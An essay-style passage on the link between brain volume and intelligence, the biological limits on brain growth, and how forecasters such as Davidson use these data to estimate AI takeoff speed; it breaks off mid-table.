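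No single part of the brain seems to explain the link between brain size and intelligence. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers whether bigger brains help because they contain a bigger region for matching patterns. Cox and colleagues found that people with higher *g* tended to have more volume in every cortical region they measured. The strongest link, about 0.25, was with the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. These findings don't rule out one region being responsible, because people with big brains tend to have more volume in all regions.

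### What a correlation of 0.24 means

In Cox's sample, brain volume averaged 1,168 cubic centimetres (cm³), with a standard deviation (SD) of 111 cm³, or 9.5% of the average. If r is the correlation between brain volume and IQ, a person whose brain is one SD larger than average should have an IQ about r SDs, or r × 15 points, above average. The square of r is the share of the variance in IQ (a measure of how much people's IQs differ) that volume accounts for.

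| Correlation | Extra IQ points for one SD more volume | Share of variance | Chance that the larger-brained of two people has the higher IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 2.9 | 3.6% | 56% |
| 0.24 | 3.6 | 5.8% | 58% |
| 0.276 | 4.1 | 7.6% | 59% |

Brain volume is therefore almost useless for guessing how clever someone is. Nave and colleagues give an even smaller share of variance, 2.1%, because they counted only what volume adds after accounting for sex, height and other factors. Nave's co-author Philipp Koellinger told Penn Today that things other than brain size explain about 98% of the variation. In the same study, people with an extra 100 cm³ of brain scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on the short test, or about two IQ points. The Association for Psychological Science's *Bigger Brains Linked With Slightly Better Cognitive Performance* reports that they also had less than five months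 of extra schooling.

A forecaster needs the slope, which is three or four IQ points for a 9.5% increase in volume, rather than the share of variance. The share of variance depends on how much brains vary in size, and they vary very little. If they varied five times as widely and each extra cubic centimetre had the same effect as it does now, volume would account for about 60% of the variance in IQ instead of 5.8%. The slope is not obviously small, but 9.5% is only 0.04 orders of magnitude, so extending the line to a tenfold increase is a huge extrapolation.

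Extrapolating even modestly from the link between brain volume and intelligence is risky, because Nave and colleagues found that it seemed weaker or absent among people with the largest and smallest brains. Some of these people may have had medical conditions that affect brain growth.

### Health, ageing and social conditions

The correlation could exist even if brain size had no effect on intelligence. Poor nutrition in childhood, for example, might reduce both. It also tends to make people shorter, so controlling for height should remove some of its influence. When Nave and colleagues did this, the correlation fell only from 0.21 to 0.19.

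They also controlled for social conditions, using place of birth and an index of neighbourhood poverty based on unemployment, overcrowding, and car and home ownership. The correlation was again 0.19. But the index describes where people lived as adults, which is a poor measure of the conditions they grew up in.

Ageing could also cause the correlation, because brains shrink and test scores fall in later life. Cox and colleagues adjusted for age and excluded people with neurological diseases, and found correlations of 0.29 in participants under 63 and 0.31 in those over 63. Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 for children and adolescents as well as for adults, so ageing can't be the main explanation.

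Even if learning enlarges the brain, schooling can't explain much of the link between test scores and head size. According to *Genetic variants for head size share genes and pathways with cancer*, the head is close to its full size by the age of six, and most schooling comes later.

### Comparing siblings

Siblings share parents, a home and usually a neighbourhood, so if the sibling with the bigger brain also tends to score higher on intelligence tests, differences between families can't explain the link.

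Comparing siblings also accounts for the effects of mate choice, as Lee and Morris (2025) explain. Suppose that clever people tend to marry people with large brains, perhaps because they prefer tall partners. Their children would inherit genes for both traits, so the traits would become correlated across the population even if neither affected the other. Within a family, however, chance decides which of a parent's two copies of each gene a child gets. A child who gets the copy for a bigger brain is therefore no more likely than a sibling to get a separate gene for higher intelligence.

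Early studies of siblings found no link between brain volume and intelligence. In 2000, Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues argued in *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* that earlier work had confused the effects of biology with those of family environment. But they had scanned only 36 pairs of sisters. If the true correlation within families is 0.18, a study of that size would detect it less than one time in five.

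*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples. Among 1,022 people in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study, the correlation between brain volume and intelligence within families was 0.18. Among 2,698 people in a Minnesota study of twins and families, the correlation between head circumference and intelligence within families was 0.19. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, so they are best compared with Cox's 0.276. They are about two thirds as large, and the rest of the correlation may come from differences between families. This split is rough because the samples differ in age and nationality.

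Comparing siblings doesn't control for everything, because one may have had a difficult birth or a serious illness that affected both brain growth and test scores. Genetic studies can help, because a childhood illness doesn't change a person's genes.

### Genetic evidence

A genome-wide association study tests millions of points where people's DNA differs to find variants that are more common in people with more of some trait. If bigger brains make people more intelligent, every variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence at least slightly. But a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in another way, such as by improving how synapses change during learning.

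Lee and Morris describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 17 million tries. Of the 243 variants most clearly linked to IQ, only 151 (62%) affected brain volume in the same direction. That is more than the half expected by chance, but many causes of intelligence may still have nothing to do with brain size.

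Lee and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in 2019 with a method that also uses variants with weaker effects. They used years of education as a stand-in for intelligence because geneticists have education data for far more people. On a scale where 1 means that one trait fully accounts for the genetic link with the other, brain size scored 0.72. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, a separate analysis of infants, found that children with genes for larger heads later did better on intelligence tests. Genes for greater birth weight or length had no such effect, so being a bigger baby doesn't seem to explain the advantage.

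However, Lee and Morris report that the 24-out-of-24 pattern weakens when larger studies add more variants. They suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain important regions. The genes associated with brain volume and intelligence also overlap only modestly. In *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (2020), Jansen and colleagues estimate a genetic correlation of 0.24.

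Together, the sibling and genetic results make it likely that brain size, or something closely tied to it, affects intelligence. The within-family correlation of 0.18 is the best estimate of the effect's size. It implies 2.7 IQ points for each SD of brain volume, compared with 4.1 if all of Cox's correlation were causal.

A brain half the average size would be 5.3 SDs below average, so extrapolating linearly from the scanning studies predicts a loss of 14 to 22 IQ points. Among people who had a hemisphere removed, those with the best-documented histories lost between 5 and 24 points. The overlap supports the extrapolation only weakly, because the patients' losses varied widely and a halved brain is far outside the range of the scanning studies.

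### Men, women and neuron counts

Men's brains are on average about 1.4 SDs larger than women's. If brain size had the same effect between the sexes as within each sex, men should score four to six IQ points higher on average. But men and women differ little or not at all in average intelligence, according to studies that Cox and colleagues cite.

Brain volume correlates with intelligence in both men and women. Cox and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes, and Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 for both. These larger analyses don't support the contrast in *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence*, which found a significant correlation in women in every group but no significant correlation in men in two of them.

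In 1997, Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated the number of cortical neurons in 94 Danish brains. Men had an average of 23 billion and women 19 billion, about a sixth fewer, so women's neurons are not packed tightly enough to make up for their smaller brains. Like volume, then, neuron number is lower in women even though they do just as well on the tests.

Volume is also an imperfect guide to the number of neurons. The highest count in the study was more than twice the lowest, but in a group of 94 people with the spread of volumes that Cox and colleagues found, the largest brain would typically be only about 1.6 times as big as the smallest. Counting errors and age explain some of the extra variation, but two people with equally large brains can probably have quite different numbers of neurons. If intelligence depends on the number of neurons rather than on volume, its correlation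 with volume understates the effect of size. As far as Alexander knows, nobody has tested whether people with higher IQs have more neurons.

Something else must make up for women's smaller brains. Nave told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that the cortex tends to be thicker in women, but thickness is a weak candidate because its correlation with *g* in Moodie's study was less than half that of cortical volume. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* plausibly suggests that several features of the brain's structure, function and connections compensate, but doesn't identify them. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a brain 11% larger is more intelligent if it also differs in other ways.

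### Why people differ so much

Beren Millidge, who compared brain regions with language models, has pointed out that this evidence is puzzling because scaling laws predict that small differences in size should barely matter. Under the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a network 9.5% larger has only 3% less of the loss that comes from limited size. A network 1.8 times larger, which is the gap between a brain three SDs above average and one three SDs below, would have only 18% less. Yet people three SDs above the average IQ make a large share of scientific advances, while people three SDs below it struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

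Millidge considers four explanations, some of which imply that an AI system could pass through the whole range of human intelligence with very little extra compute.

Many important tasks may become possible at around the human level, so that a tiny reduction in loss makes a big difference to what someone can do. For example, if a proof has 100 steps that all have to be right, a person who gets 4% of steps wrong will complete it 2% of the time, while a person who gets 1% wrong will complete it 37% of the time.

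Thresholds like these surely exist, but they can't solve the puzzle alone. They would magnify the effect of brain size on ability, but people with bigger brains would still reliably have more ability. Of two people, the one with the bigger brain has the higher IQ only about 58% of the time. Most of the variation in IQ must therefore come from something other than size, and thresholds can only magnify its effect.

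The differences in intelligence between people may be tiny and look large only to us. Test makers drop questions that everyone or nobody can answer, so IQ tests concentrate on the narrow range of problems that some people can solve and others can't. Someone with an IQ of 60 can still recognise faces, hold a conversation and cross a busy room, all of which require difficult computation.

Unlike test questions, scientific discoveries weren't selected to make people look different. Small differences in ability might still lead to large differences in achievement, because the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first and because difficult work often requires several strengths at once. IQ only ranks people against each other, so it can't measure how wide the human range is.

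**Harmful mutations.** Everyone carries many slightly damaging mutations, and people with fewer of them may have brains that work better than others of the same size. Millidge suggests that mutations make neural signals noisier. Noise would do little harm to quick tasks such as recognising an object, but it would ruin long chains of reasoning. It would also slow people's reactions, because a noisy brain needs more time to identify things reliably. This would explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster.

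Lee and Morris report that a very large number of genetic variants each affect intelligence by a tiny amount, and adding up many small effects produces a bell curve. They also cite a study in which a genetic score for IQ kept about 80% of its predictive power when the researchers used only the random genetic differences between children and their parents, so genes do cause some of the differences in IQ. The variants tend to affect how neurons develop and how synapses work.

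None of this shows that the variants are harmful mutations. Association studies mostly find common variants, and natural selection tends to keep seriously harmful ones rare. Faster reactions aren't evidence for mutations in particular either, since better wiring could also make reactions faster.

If Millidge is right, a person with no harmful mutations in the brain would be cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, without having a bigger brain. Forecasts that use brain size to estimate the compute needed for human-level AI would then be estimating the compute for well above ordinary human ability. AI could fall short of that level and still match most people.

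**Differences in wiring.** Some people's brains may have a better architecture and so get more ability from the same number of neurons. Millidge doubts this because big differences in architecture should show up in brain scans and produce distinct groups of people instead of a smooth bell curve of ability. But wiring could also differ in many small ways, such as how quickly synapses change. Similar settings can affect how well an artificial network learns.

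So far, brain scans have revealed little besides total volume that helps explain differences in intelligence. Cox and colleagues combined the volumes of grey and white matter with signs of damage and two measures of the quality of the brain's long-distance wiring. Together these explained about 6% of the variance in *g*, no more than total volume does alone, and the two wiring measures did not add significantly. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* tested three summary measures of how well brain regions communicate and found no consistent link with intelligence across data sets.

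*Choosing explanation over performance* had more success by predicting intelligence from individual connections. The predictions improved as the researchers used more connections, which suggests the relevant differences are spread widely across the brain. But the predictions were much less accurate for people from other studies.

These results are evidence against large, simple differences in wiring, but they barely test for finer ones. Many scans have a resolution of about two millimetres, and a cube of cortex that wide contains more than 100,000 neurons.

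Differences in learning may matter too. A child interested enough in numbers to think about them at the dinner table gets far more practice at mathematics than one who isn't. Interests can't be the only cause, though, because they wouldn't explain why there is a general factor *g*.

Millidge favours a combination of thresholds and harmful mutations, with the narrow point of view playing a small part. The evidence fits a slightly broader version, in which many small differences in how well brains work cause most of the variation and thresholds magnify their effects. Mutations and fine wiring are hard to separate as causes, since a mutation could do its damage by changing the wiring.

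This would also explain why brain size predicts ability better across species than among people. Comparing two people is like comparing two networks trained with different settings on chips with different faults. Averaging over a whole species cancels out much of that variation, and brain size differs far more between species than between people.

People with IQs above 145 typically have brains of fairly ordinary size, so large gains in intelligence can also come from factors other than size. If IQ kept rising linearly with brain volume, adding 45 points through size alone would take a brain 2 to 2.6 times as large as average.

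## What stops brains from growing, and whether that would stop AI

A brain 2 to 2.6 times the average size would measure roughly 2,300 to 3,000 cm³, and nobody on record has had a healthy one that large. The novelist Ivan Turgenev's famously large brain weighed about 2,000 grams. Human brains have stayed roughly the same size for some 300,000 years. If the width of the birth canal stopped them from growing, AI has no such obstacle, but if extra tissue was adding less and less ability, AI developers might run into the same problem.

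### Food and heat

Brains use a lot of energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that most mammals use 3 to 4% of their resting energy for the brain, monkeys and apes about 8%, and human adults 20 to 25%.

The brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy in childhood. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* used brain scans to estimate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. At its childhood peak, the brain's consumption equals 66% of the body's resting energy use and 43% of a child's daily energy needs. Children's bodies grow slowly when their brains use the most energy. Older figures in the subplate paper put the brain's share of resting energy at 87% in newborns and 44% at age five, so the timing of the peak is uncertain. The anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa told Harvard University that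 as childhood learning came to take more energy, it slowed the body's growth and delayed maturity, which left more time for learning.

Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that the brain's energy use across mammals rises with its volume to the power of 0.86, so doubling the volume multiplies energy use by about 1.8. An adult's brain uses 20% of the body's resting energy, so doubling its volume would raise the body's resting energy needs by about 16%. A child at the age when the brain takes its largest share of energy would need about 35% more food a day, or would have to grow even more slowly.

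Some researchers think the time needed to find food kept other apes' brains from growing larger. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* argues that an ape eating raw food doesn't have enough hours in the day to get the calories for both a gorilla's body and a human's brain. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, great apes may spend up to eight hours a day foraging, and Herculano-Houzel believes our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking. The researcher Karin Isler objected in National Geographic that the argument rests mainly on gorillas, whose leafy diet takes unusually long to eat. Our ancestors might also have gotten the calories by eating more meat and fat, without cooking.

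Animals seem to make different trade-offs for bigger brains. The large-brained guppies had smaller guts, but Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* describes a comparison of 100 mammal species that found no trade-off between brain and gut size and instead linked brain size to body fat.

None of this is a hard physical limit. In *Evolution of the human brain*, Hofman (2014) notes that the brain produces only about 15 watts of heat, which the blood carries away, and that a larger heart and stronger circulation could supply a bigger brain. He cites a 1995 analysis by Cochrane and colleagues in which heat and energy supply alone would not stop growth until the brain was at least ten times its present size. The need for food could have stopped growth much sooner, if the extra thinking wasn't worth the extra calories.

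### The birth canal

A human baby's head fits tightly through its mother's pelvis. Walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, but a large-brained baby needs a wide birth canal, a conflict the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called the "obstetrical dilemma". He thought the evolutionary compromise was for babies to be born with immature brains. *Take it to the limit* reports that a human newborn's brain is 28% of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates.

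*The Obstetrical Dilemma* (Nelson, 2016) sets out the case against this explanation. Human pregnancies last about 38 weeks, compared with 32 to 34 in chimpanzees and 37 in gorillas, so human babies aren't born early by ape standards. Holly Dunsworth has proposed that birth happens when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply. If so, a wider pelvis would not allow a longer pregnancy.

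The dispute is partly about whether wide hips make walking harder. Warrener and colleagues found no link between hip width and the energy used in walking or running in a small group of American students. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, cite a reanalysis of the same data in which wider hips were weakly linked to higher energy use in women. They also argue that a wide birth canal puts more strain on the muscles that hold up the bladder and womb. The risk of damage to those muscles rises gradually with width, whereas a canal slightly too narrow for the baby can be fatal.

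More recent evidence supports a trade-off, though not a simple one. *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (Xu, Kun and colleagues, 2025) analysed 31,115 body scans from UK Biobank. People with larger birth canals tended to walk more slowly and had a higher risk of hip arthritis, but less back pain. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* found no robust link between the shape of the pelvis and complications at birth, which suggests that the size of the pelvis relative to the baby matters more.

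Even if the dilemma is real, it limits brain size at birth, not in adulthood. A human brain grows from about 400 cm³ at birth to about 1,300 cm³ in adulthood, and Hofman sees no reason why more of the growth couldn't happen after birth. The brain would then need even more energy during childhood, when its energy demands are already highest.

### More wiring for every neuron

A bigger brain also needs more long-distance wiring. If each of U regions sent a fibre to every other region, the brain would need U × (U − 1) fibres. Ten regions would need 90 and twenty would need 380, so doubling the number of regions would more than quadruple the number of fibres.

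Real brains avoid most of that wiring by leaving many regions unconnected, but white matter, which contains the long-distance fibres, still grows faster than grey. In monkeys, apes and humans, Hofman found that grey matter volume rises almost in proportion to brain volume (an exponent of 0.985), while white matter volume rises with an exponent of 1.241. Doubling brain volume therefore multiplies grey matter by 1.98 and white matter by 2.36.

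| Primate brain | Share that is white matter |
|---|---|
| Pygmy marmoset | 9% |
| Monkey with a brain of 100 cm³ | 22% |
| Human | 35% |
| Hypothetical brain of 3,000 cm³ | 49% |
| Hypothetical brain of 10,000 cm³ | 65% |

The pattern extends beyond primates. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024) found in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* that white matter volume rises with grey matter volume to the power of 1.16. Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019) deny in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* that a single power law holds for all mammals, and explain the ratio of white to grey matter by how the cortex folds. Growing a larger brain may also be easier for primates than for some other animals. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that the ratio rises more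 slowly with the number of cortical neurons in primates than in rodents.

Even with this extra white matter, large brains are less well connected than small ones. Ardesch (2021), in *Scaling principles of white matter connectivity*, compared 14 primate species whose brains varied 350-fold in size. Bigger brains had sparser long-range connections, so signals had to take longer routes. Karbowski estimates that the chance of a direct connection between two cortical neurons scales with grey matter volume to the power of −0.8, so doubling the volume would reduce it by about 43%.

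Karbowski also derived a relation that shows why a brain can't simply add more wiring:

W/G ∝ G^(−0.1) × K³ × Q^1.5 / τ²

W and G are the volumes of white and grey matter, K is the number of cortical areas, Q is the chance that two areas are connected, and τ is the average delay between them. If the volume of grey matter stayed the same, doubling the number of areas without losing connections or speed would take eight times as much white matter. Halving the delay would take four times as much.

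Hofman estimates a maximum useful brain size from the growth of the cortex and its wiring, which take up a larger share of a primate brain as it grows. If this trend continued, the rest of the brain would reach its greatest volume, 366 cm³, when the whole brain was about 3,500 cm³. In larger brains, that remaining part would shrink, disappearing when the whole brain reached about 8,750 cm³. Hofman concludes that processing capacity would peak at about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the size of a human brain.

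This is a weak basis for a limit on intelligence. The model extrapolates a trend to brains more than twice the size of any living primate's, and the volume left for deeper structures doesn't measure what the whole brain can do. An elephant's brain already weighs about 4,600 grams, though its neurons are much less densely packed than a primate's.

Cochrane and colleagues modelled processing capacity more directly, by weighing the number of connections against the speed of signals. In their model, capacity peaked at about twice the present human brain volume, and they estimated that the human brain is 20 to 30% below that peak. By that estimate, doubling the brain's volume would increase its capacity by only 25 to 43%, and growing it further would reduce capacity.

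### Slower signals

Signals take longer to cross a bigger brain unless its fibres carry them faster. Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues (2015), in *The corpus callosum in primates*, measured the fibres that join the two hemispheres in 14 species whose brains varied 97-fold in mass. The estimated crossing time ranged from 3 to 9 milliseconds for the fastest fibres and from 11 to 38 milliseconds for typical ones. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but the fibres in larger brains are not thick enough to make up fully for the extra distance.

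Thicker fibres take up more space and use more energy. According to Scientific American, doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster, because speed rises with the square root of width. A brain with twice the volume is about 26% longer in each direction. For signals to cross it in the same time, a fibre that follows this rule would have to be 26% longer and 59% wider, so it would take up 3.2 times as much space. Many long fibres have a fatty coating, myelin, which gives them more speed for their width. *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008) found that bigger brains contain more of these coated fibres, and that the fastest signals cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds in animals from shrews to whales.

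Shrinking the neurons wouldn't help much either. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist quoted by Scientific American, calculates that fibres thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres would be too noisy to use. A signal starts when tiny gates in the fibre open, and a thin fibre has so few gates that one opening by accident can set it off. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already fire by accident about six times a second.

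Large brains partly avoid these delays by doing more of their work locally. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* found that larger human brains favour links within a hemisphere over links between the two. The neuroscientist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that the many specialised areas of large brains are a way to cope with the connection problem, not a sign that the animal is smarter, though they could be both. Delays slow each exchange but don't make hard problems unsolvable, so they are unlikely to cancel the benefits of a larger brain by themselves.

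### Would a doubled brain need 60 years to grow up?

Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, suggests that scaling laws could explain why evolution did not make our brains bigger. The argument starts from a formula for two fully trained networks, A and B, that differ only in size:

P_A/(P_A + P_B) = N_A/(N_A + N_B)

P is performance and N is the number of parameters. The formula comes from Gros's work with Oren Neumann on game-playing AI, where it implies that a network twice as big as its opponent wins about two thirds of their games. The compute needed for training grows as N². Gros reasons that if an ordinary human brain takes 15 years to train, a brain twice as big would take four times as long, or 60 years. He adds that performance stays fairly flat during most of training and rises quickly near the end, so the bigger brain would do worse than an ordinary one for the first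 40 or 50 years.

The 60-year figure is too high because training time doesn't rise as fast as compute. A brain with twice as many synapses needs four times the compute, but it also does about twice as many operations per second, so training takes twice as long, or 30 years. The rule that data should grow in proportion to size gives the same answer, since a doubled brain needs twice the experience. If operations per second rise only by a factor of 1.8, as energy use does in Karbowski's data, training takes about 33 years.

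Correcting the figure from 60 years to 30 matters a great deal because an animal might die at any time. If 1.5% of people died each year, about 80% of those alive at 15 would reach 30, but only about half would reach 60. Waiting until 30 is still a serious drawback, but it leaves time to raise children.

Under the scaling law, the doubled brain should be slightly ahead of a normal one at every age. In the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a larger network has a lower loss than a smaller one after any given amount of data. The 30 years is the training time that makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute, so it doesn't imply that the bigger brain would do worse while growing up. Gros's claim about late improvement is true of some individual skills, which networks acquire suddenly, but the overall loss of a language model falls fastest at the start.

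### A brain already too big for its lifetime

Cannell uses the same scaling laws to make a different argument, that human brains are already too big for the data a lifetime provides. The rule of Hoffmann and colleagues recommends millions of years of education, and to fit that into 30 years, a person would have to take in the equivalent of two million tokens every second.

On these assumptions, extra brain size would help very little. If experience arrives at one token per second, doubling the size of a 15-year-old's brain would lower the loss only as much as two more weeks of experience would.

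This can't be right as it stands, because among people even a 9.5% difference in brain volume goes with a difference of about three IQ points. One possible error is in the conversion of experience into tokens. The eyes alone send the brain millions of bits a second, which might make up most of the shortfall. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, finds this explanation unconvincing. People blind from birth lose most of this stream and can still be highly intelligent, so human learning probably doesn't depend on raw bandwidth. People also choose what to look at and ask about, which may teach them far more per second than a random stream of text.

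A brain that is too big by the rule could still be the best one available to evolution. The rule minimises total compute, so it counts doubling the data the same as doubling the parameters. For an animal, though, extra neurons may be much less of a burden than extra years of childhood.

Cannell also points out that elephants and whales have room for enormous brains, yet their neuron and synapse counts are within about a factor of ten of ours. This fits the idea that a larger brain stops helping when an animal gets too little data in its lifetime to make use of it. But these animals also live very differently from us and may have had little use for more intelligence.

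### When growth goes wrong

Some people have brains far larger or smaller than usual, and their cases might show what happens when brain size changes but the rest of development does not change to match.

**Megalencephaly** is a brain more than about two standard deviations larger than average for the person's age and sex. It is harmless in some families, but in others a mutation affects genes that control cell growth, such as *PTEN*, and the person may have epilepsy, autism or a severe intellectual disability. Doctors are more likely to scan people who have problems, so the published cases probably make large brains look more dangerous than they are.

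A minority of autistic children also have unusually large brains. In a 2017 study, Heather Hazlett and colleagues scanned infants who had an autistic older sibling. In those who were later diagnosed with autism, the surface of the cortex expanded unusually fast between 6 and 12 months, and so did the whole brain in the second year. David Amaral and colleagues found that about 15% of autistic boys had brains that were large for their height, and that these boys tended to gain less in IQ during childhood than other autistic boys.

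The extra volume may contain extra neurons. Eric Courchesne and colleagues reported in 2011 that seven autistic boys had 67% more neurons in the prefrontal cortex than six other boys, although their brains were only about 18% heavier than normal for their age. The sample is tiny and the boys had died young, so the exact figure means little. But if it is roughly right, adding neurons doesn't reliably add ability.

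One possible explanation is that the new neurons didn't connect properly. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* reports that the density of synapses in a child's brain peaks at two to three years and then falls as the brain removes some of them, while fibres continue to gain myelin rapidly until about ten. Faster early growth could disrupt this timetable. *Deficit of corpus callosum axons, reduced axon diameter and decreased area* found fewer and thinner fibres between the hemispheres of autistic people, whereas a larger brain would need more and thicker ones. But that study didn't test whether overgrowth was the cause.

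In **primary microcephaly**, the reverse case, mutations in genes such as *ASPM* interfere with the division of stem cells before birth, so the brain makes too few neurons. Its basic layout is often close to normal. Brain volume is commonly around half the average, and in severe cases the brain weighs about 430 grams. IQs typically range from about 30 to 80.

These scores are mostly lower than the link between brain volume and IQ predicts. If that link is a straight line, someone with a 430 cm³ brain should have an IQ 18 to 27 points below average, or 73 to 82. If each halving of the brain instead lowers IQ by the same number of points, the IQ should be 30 to 45 points below average, or 55 to 70, which is closer to what doctors observe. That might mean ability depends on proportional changes in size, but the mutations may also do harm in other ways.

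A 430-gram brain weighs about as much as a chimpanzee's, yet many people with primary microcephaly learn to talk. This is strong evidence that the human advantage in language doesn't come from brain size alone.

These conditions show that a brain can grow abnormally large without becoming more capable, but something other than size may cause the impairment, so they don't establish that a bigger brain needs a matched developmental programme. *PTEN*, for example, also affects how synapses form, so a mutation in it could impair learning in a brain of any size. Common genetic variants that slightly enlarge the brain tend to raise IQ, and guppies bred for larger brains seemed to learn better. Small increases therefore seem to work without a redesign, but nobody knows whether doubling the brain's size would.

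### Which limits AI shares

| Limit on brains | Closest counterpart in AI | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Birth canal | None | Not at all |
| Death before maturity | None | Not at all |
| Food | Electricity and money | Partly, at a vastly larger scale |
| White matter and signal delay | Communication between chips | Partly |
| One lifetime of experience | Supply of training data | Partly, since AI can pool data |
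| Matched development | Retuning a larger network | Partly, since developers can test settings |
| Less ability from each added neuron | Less improvement from each added parameter | Unclear |

A brain runs on about 15 watts, while a large AI training cluster can draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as seven million brains use. No animal could eat enough to supply that much power. Companies may struggle to find or pay for enough electricity, but they can build more power stations.

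Communication is a closer parallel between brains and AI. Chips that train one network together have to exchange results constantly, and they sit idle when results arrive late. A signal in an optical fibre crosses a 500-metre building in 2.5 microseconds, over a thousand times faster than the quickest signal crosses between the hemispheres of a primate brain, but chips also compute far faster than neurons. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that these delays would start to waste much of the hardware in three-month training runs above about 10²⁸ operations, and would make those above about 10³¹ infeasible. The lower limit was a hundred times the size of the largest run at the time. They added that different network shapes or training methods could raise both limits.

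Data could run short for AI too, since people have written a limited amount of text. But AI systems aren't limited to one lifetime of experience. Developers have trained models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which a person would need about 475,000 years to read at one token per second. Thousands of copies can also practise at once and combine what they learn. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and less well where learning requires slow, real-world experience.

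Artificial neural networks can also need retuning as they grow. A learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) that works for a small network can make a large one unstable. Greg Yang and colleagues showed in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) how to rescale the settings so that the best values stay nearly the same as a network grows. They tuned a network of 40 million parameters and used its settings for one of 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the larger network. In evolution, testing a new setting requires growing another animal, which may die if the setting is bad.

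Chips also have a problem similar to the noise in thin nerve fibres. According to Scientific American, when transistors become small enough, a single misplaced atom can change how they behave. Engineers can switch to other materials or designs, while evolution has to modify existing neurons. Developers who can't shrink the transistors can also use more chips, which, unlike neurons, don't have to fit inside a skull.

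### Why brains stopped growing

This evidence could mean that a bigger brain would still have brought much more ability, but put too great a burden on mothers and children. In that case, AI developers could keep going where evolution stopped, because they avoid most of that burden. The evidence could also mean that extra size was already adding less and less ability. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist who studies the brain, told Scientific American that diminishing returns from adding brain cells are very likely, and Laughlin also expects them.

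We can't tell which reading is right from the size at which brains stopped growing. Suppose a brain of size N increases an animal's reproductive success by b × ln(N) and reduces it by c × N, where b and c are constants. The best size is N = b/c. If b and c were both ten times larger, the best size would be the same, although a given increase in size would bring ten times the benefit. To work out the benefit from the stopping point, we would need to know how large the drawbacks were, and nobody has measured how much the drawbacks of another 100 cm³ of brain would have reduced our ancestors' number of surviving children.

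As Christiano stresses, the benefit in this calculation is also the number of surviving children, not skill at science or engineering. Once people could learn from each other, they may also have had less need to become more intelligent themselves.

Both readings may be partly true. In the formula above, every doubling of the brain adds the same benefit, b × ln(2), even though each additional neuron adds less than the one before. An animal needs more food and a longer childhood for every neuron it adds, so these diminishing returns would stop its brain from growing. They would not stop a developer who can afford to keep doubling the size of an AI system.

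## Turning brain data into estimates of takeoff speed

Two forecasters have used the link between brain volume and IQ to estimate how much ability an AI system gains each time its size doubles. In 2023, Tom Davidson used it to estimate how much more compute it would take to get from economically useful AI to AI that can do every cognitive task. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt used it to estimate how far AI would then go beyond the best people. They started from almost the same figure, and both ended up relying more on evidence from AI itself.

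### Davidson's calculation

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates the effective FLOP gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. In a summary on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes, such as self-driving cars, could bring AI to 5% of tasks, and AI that can do 50% might already be transforming the economy.

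The calculation from human brains goes as follows:

1. After a few hours with the studies, Davidson concluded that 10% more brain volume might cause a gain of about 4.5 IQ points.
2. Brain volume is roughly proportional to the number of operations a brain does per second, so 10% more operations should also bring 4.5 points.
3. Davidson assumes that an AI model gains as much from being 10% bigger as a brain does.
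4. It takes about 24 increases of 10% to make a model ten times bigger, and 24 × 4.5 is about 110 points.
5. A model ten times bigger needs ten times the data, and therefore 100 times the training compute.
6. Davidson guesses that going from an IQ of 45 to one of 155 would take AI from under a fifth of tasks to nearly all of them. That is 110 points, so the gap is a factor of 100, or 2 OOMs.

The fourth step assumes that each 10% increase in brain size adds the same number of points. If each extra cubic centimetre added the same number instead, a brain ten times as big would gain about 400 points. Researchers can hardly distinguish these two possibilities by studying people, because nearly all human brains are within a factor of 1.8 of each other in size.

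Davidson also tried different assumptions. People with bigger brains don't live longer, so a person with a brain ten times larger would use only ten times as much compute to learn. And a narrower IQ range, from 70 to 125, might be enough to cross the gap.

| How training compute grows | Gap for IQ 45 to 155 | Gap for IQ 70 to 125 |
|---|---|---|
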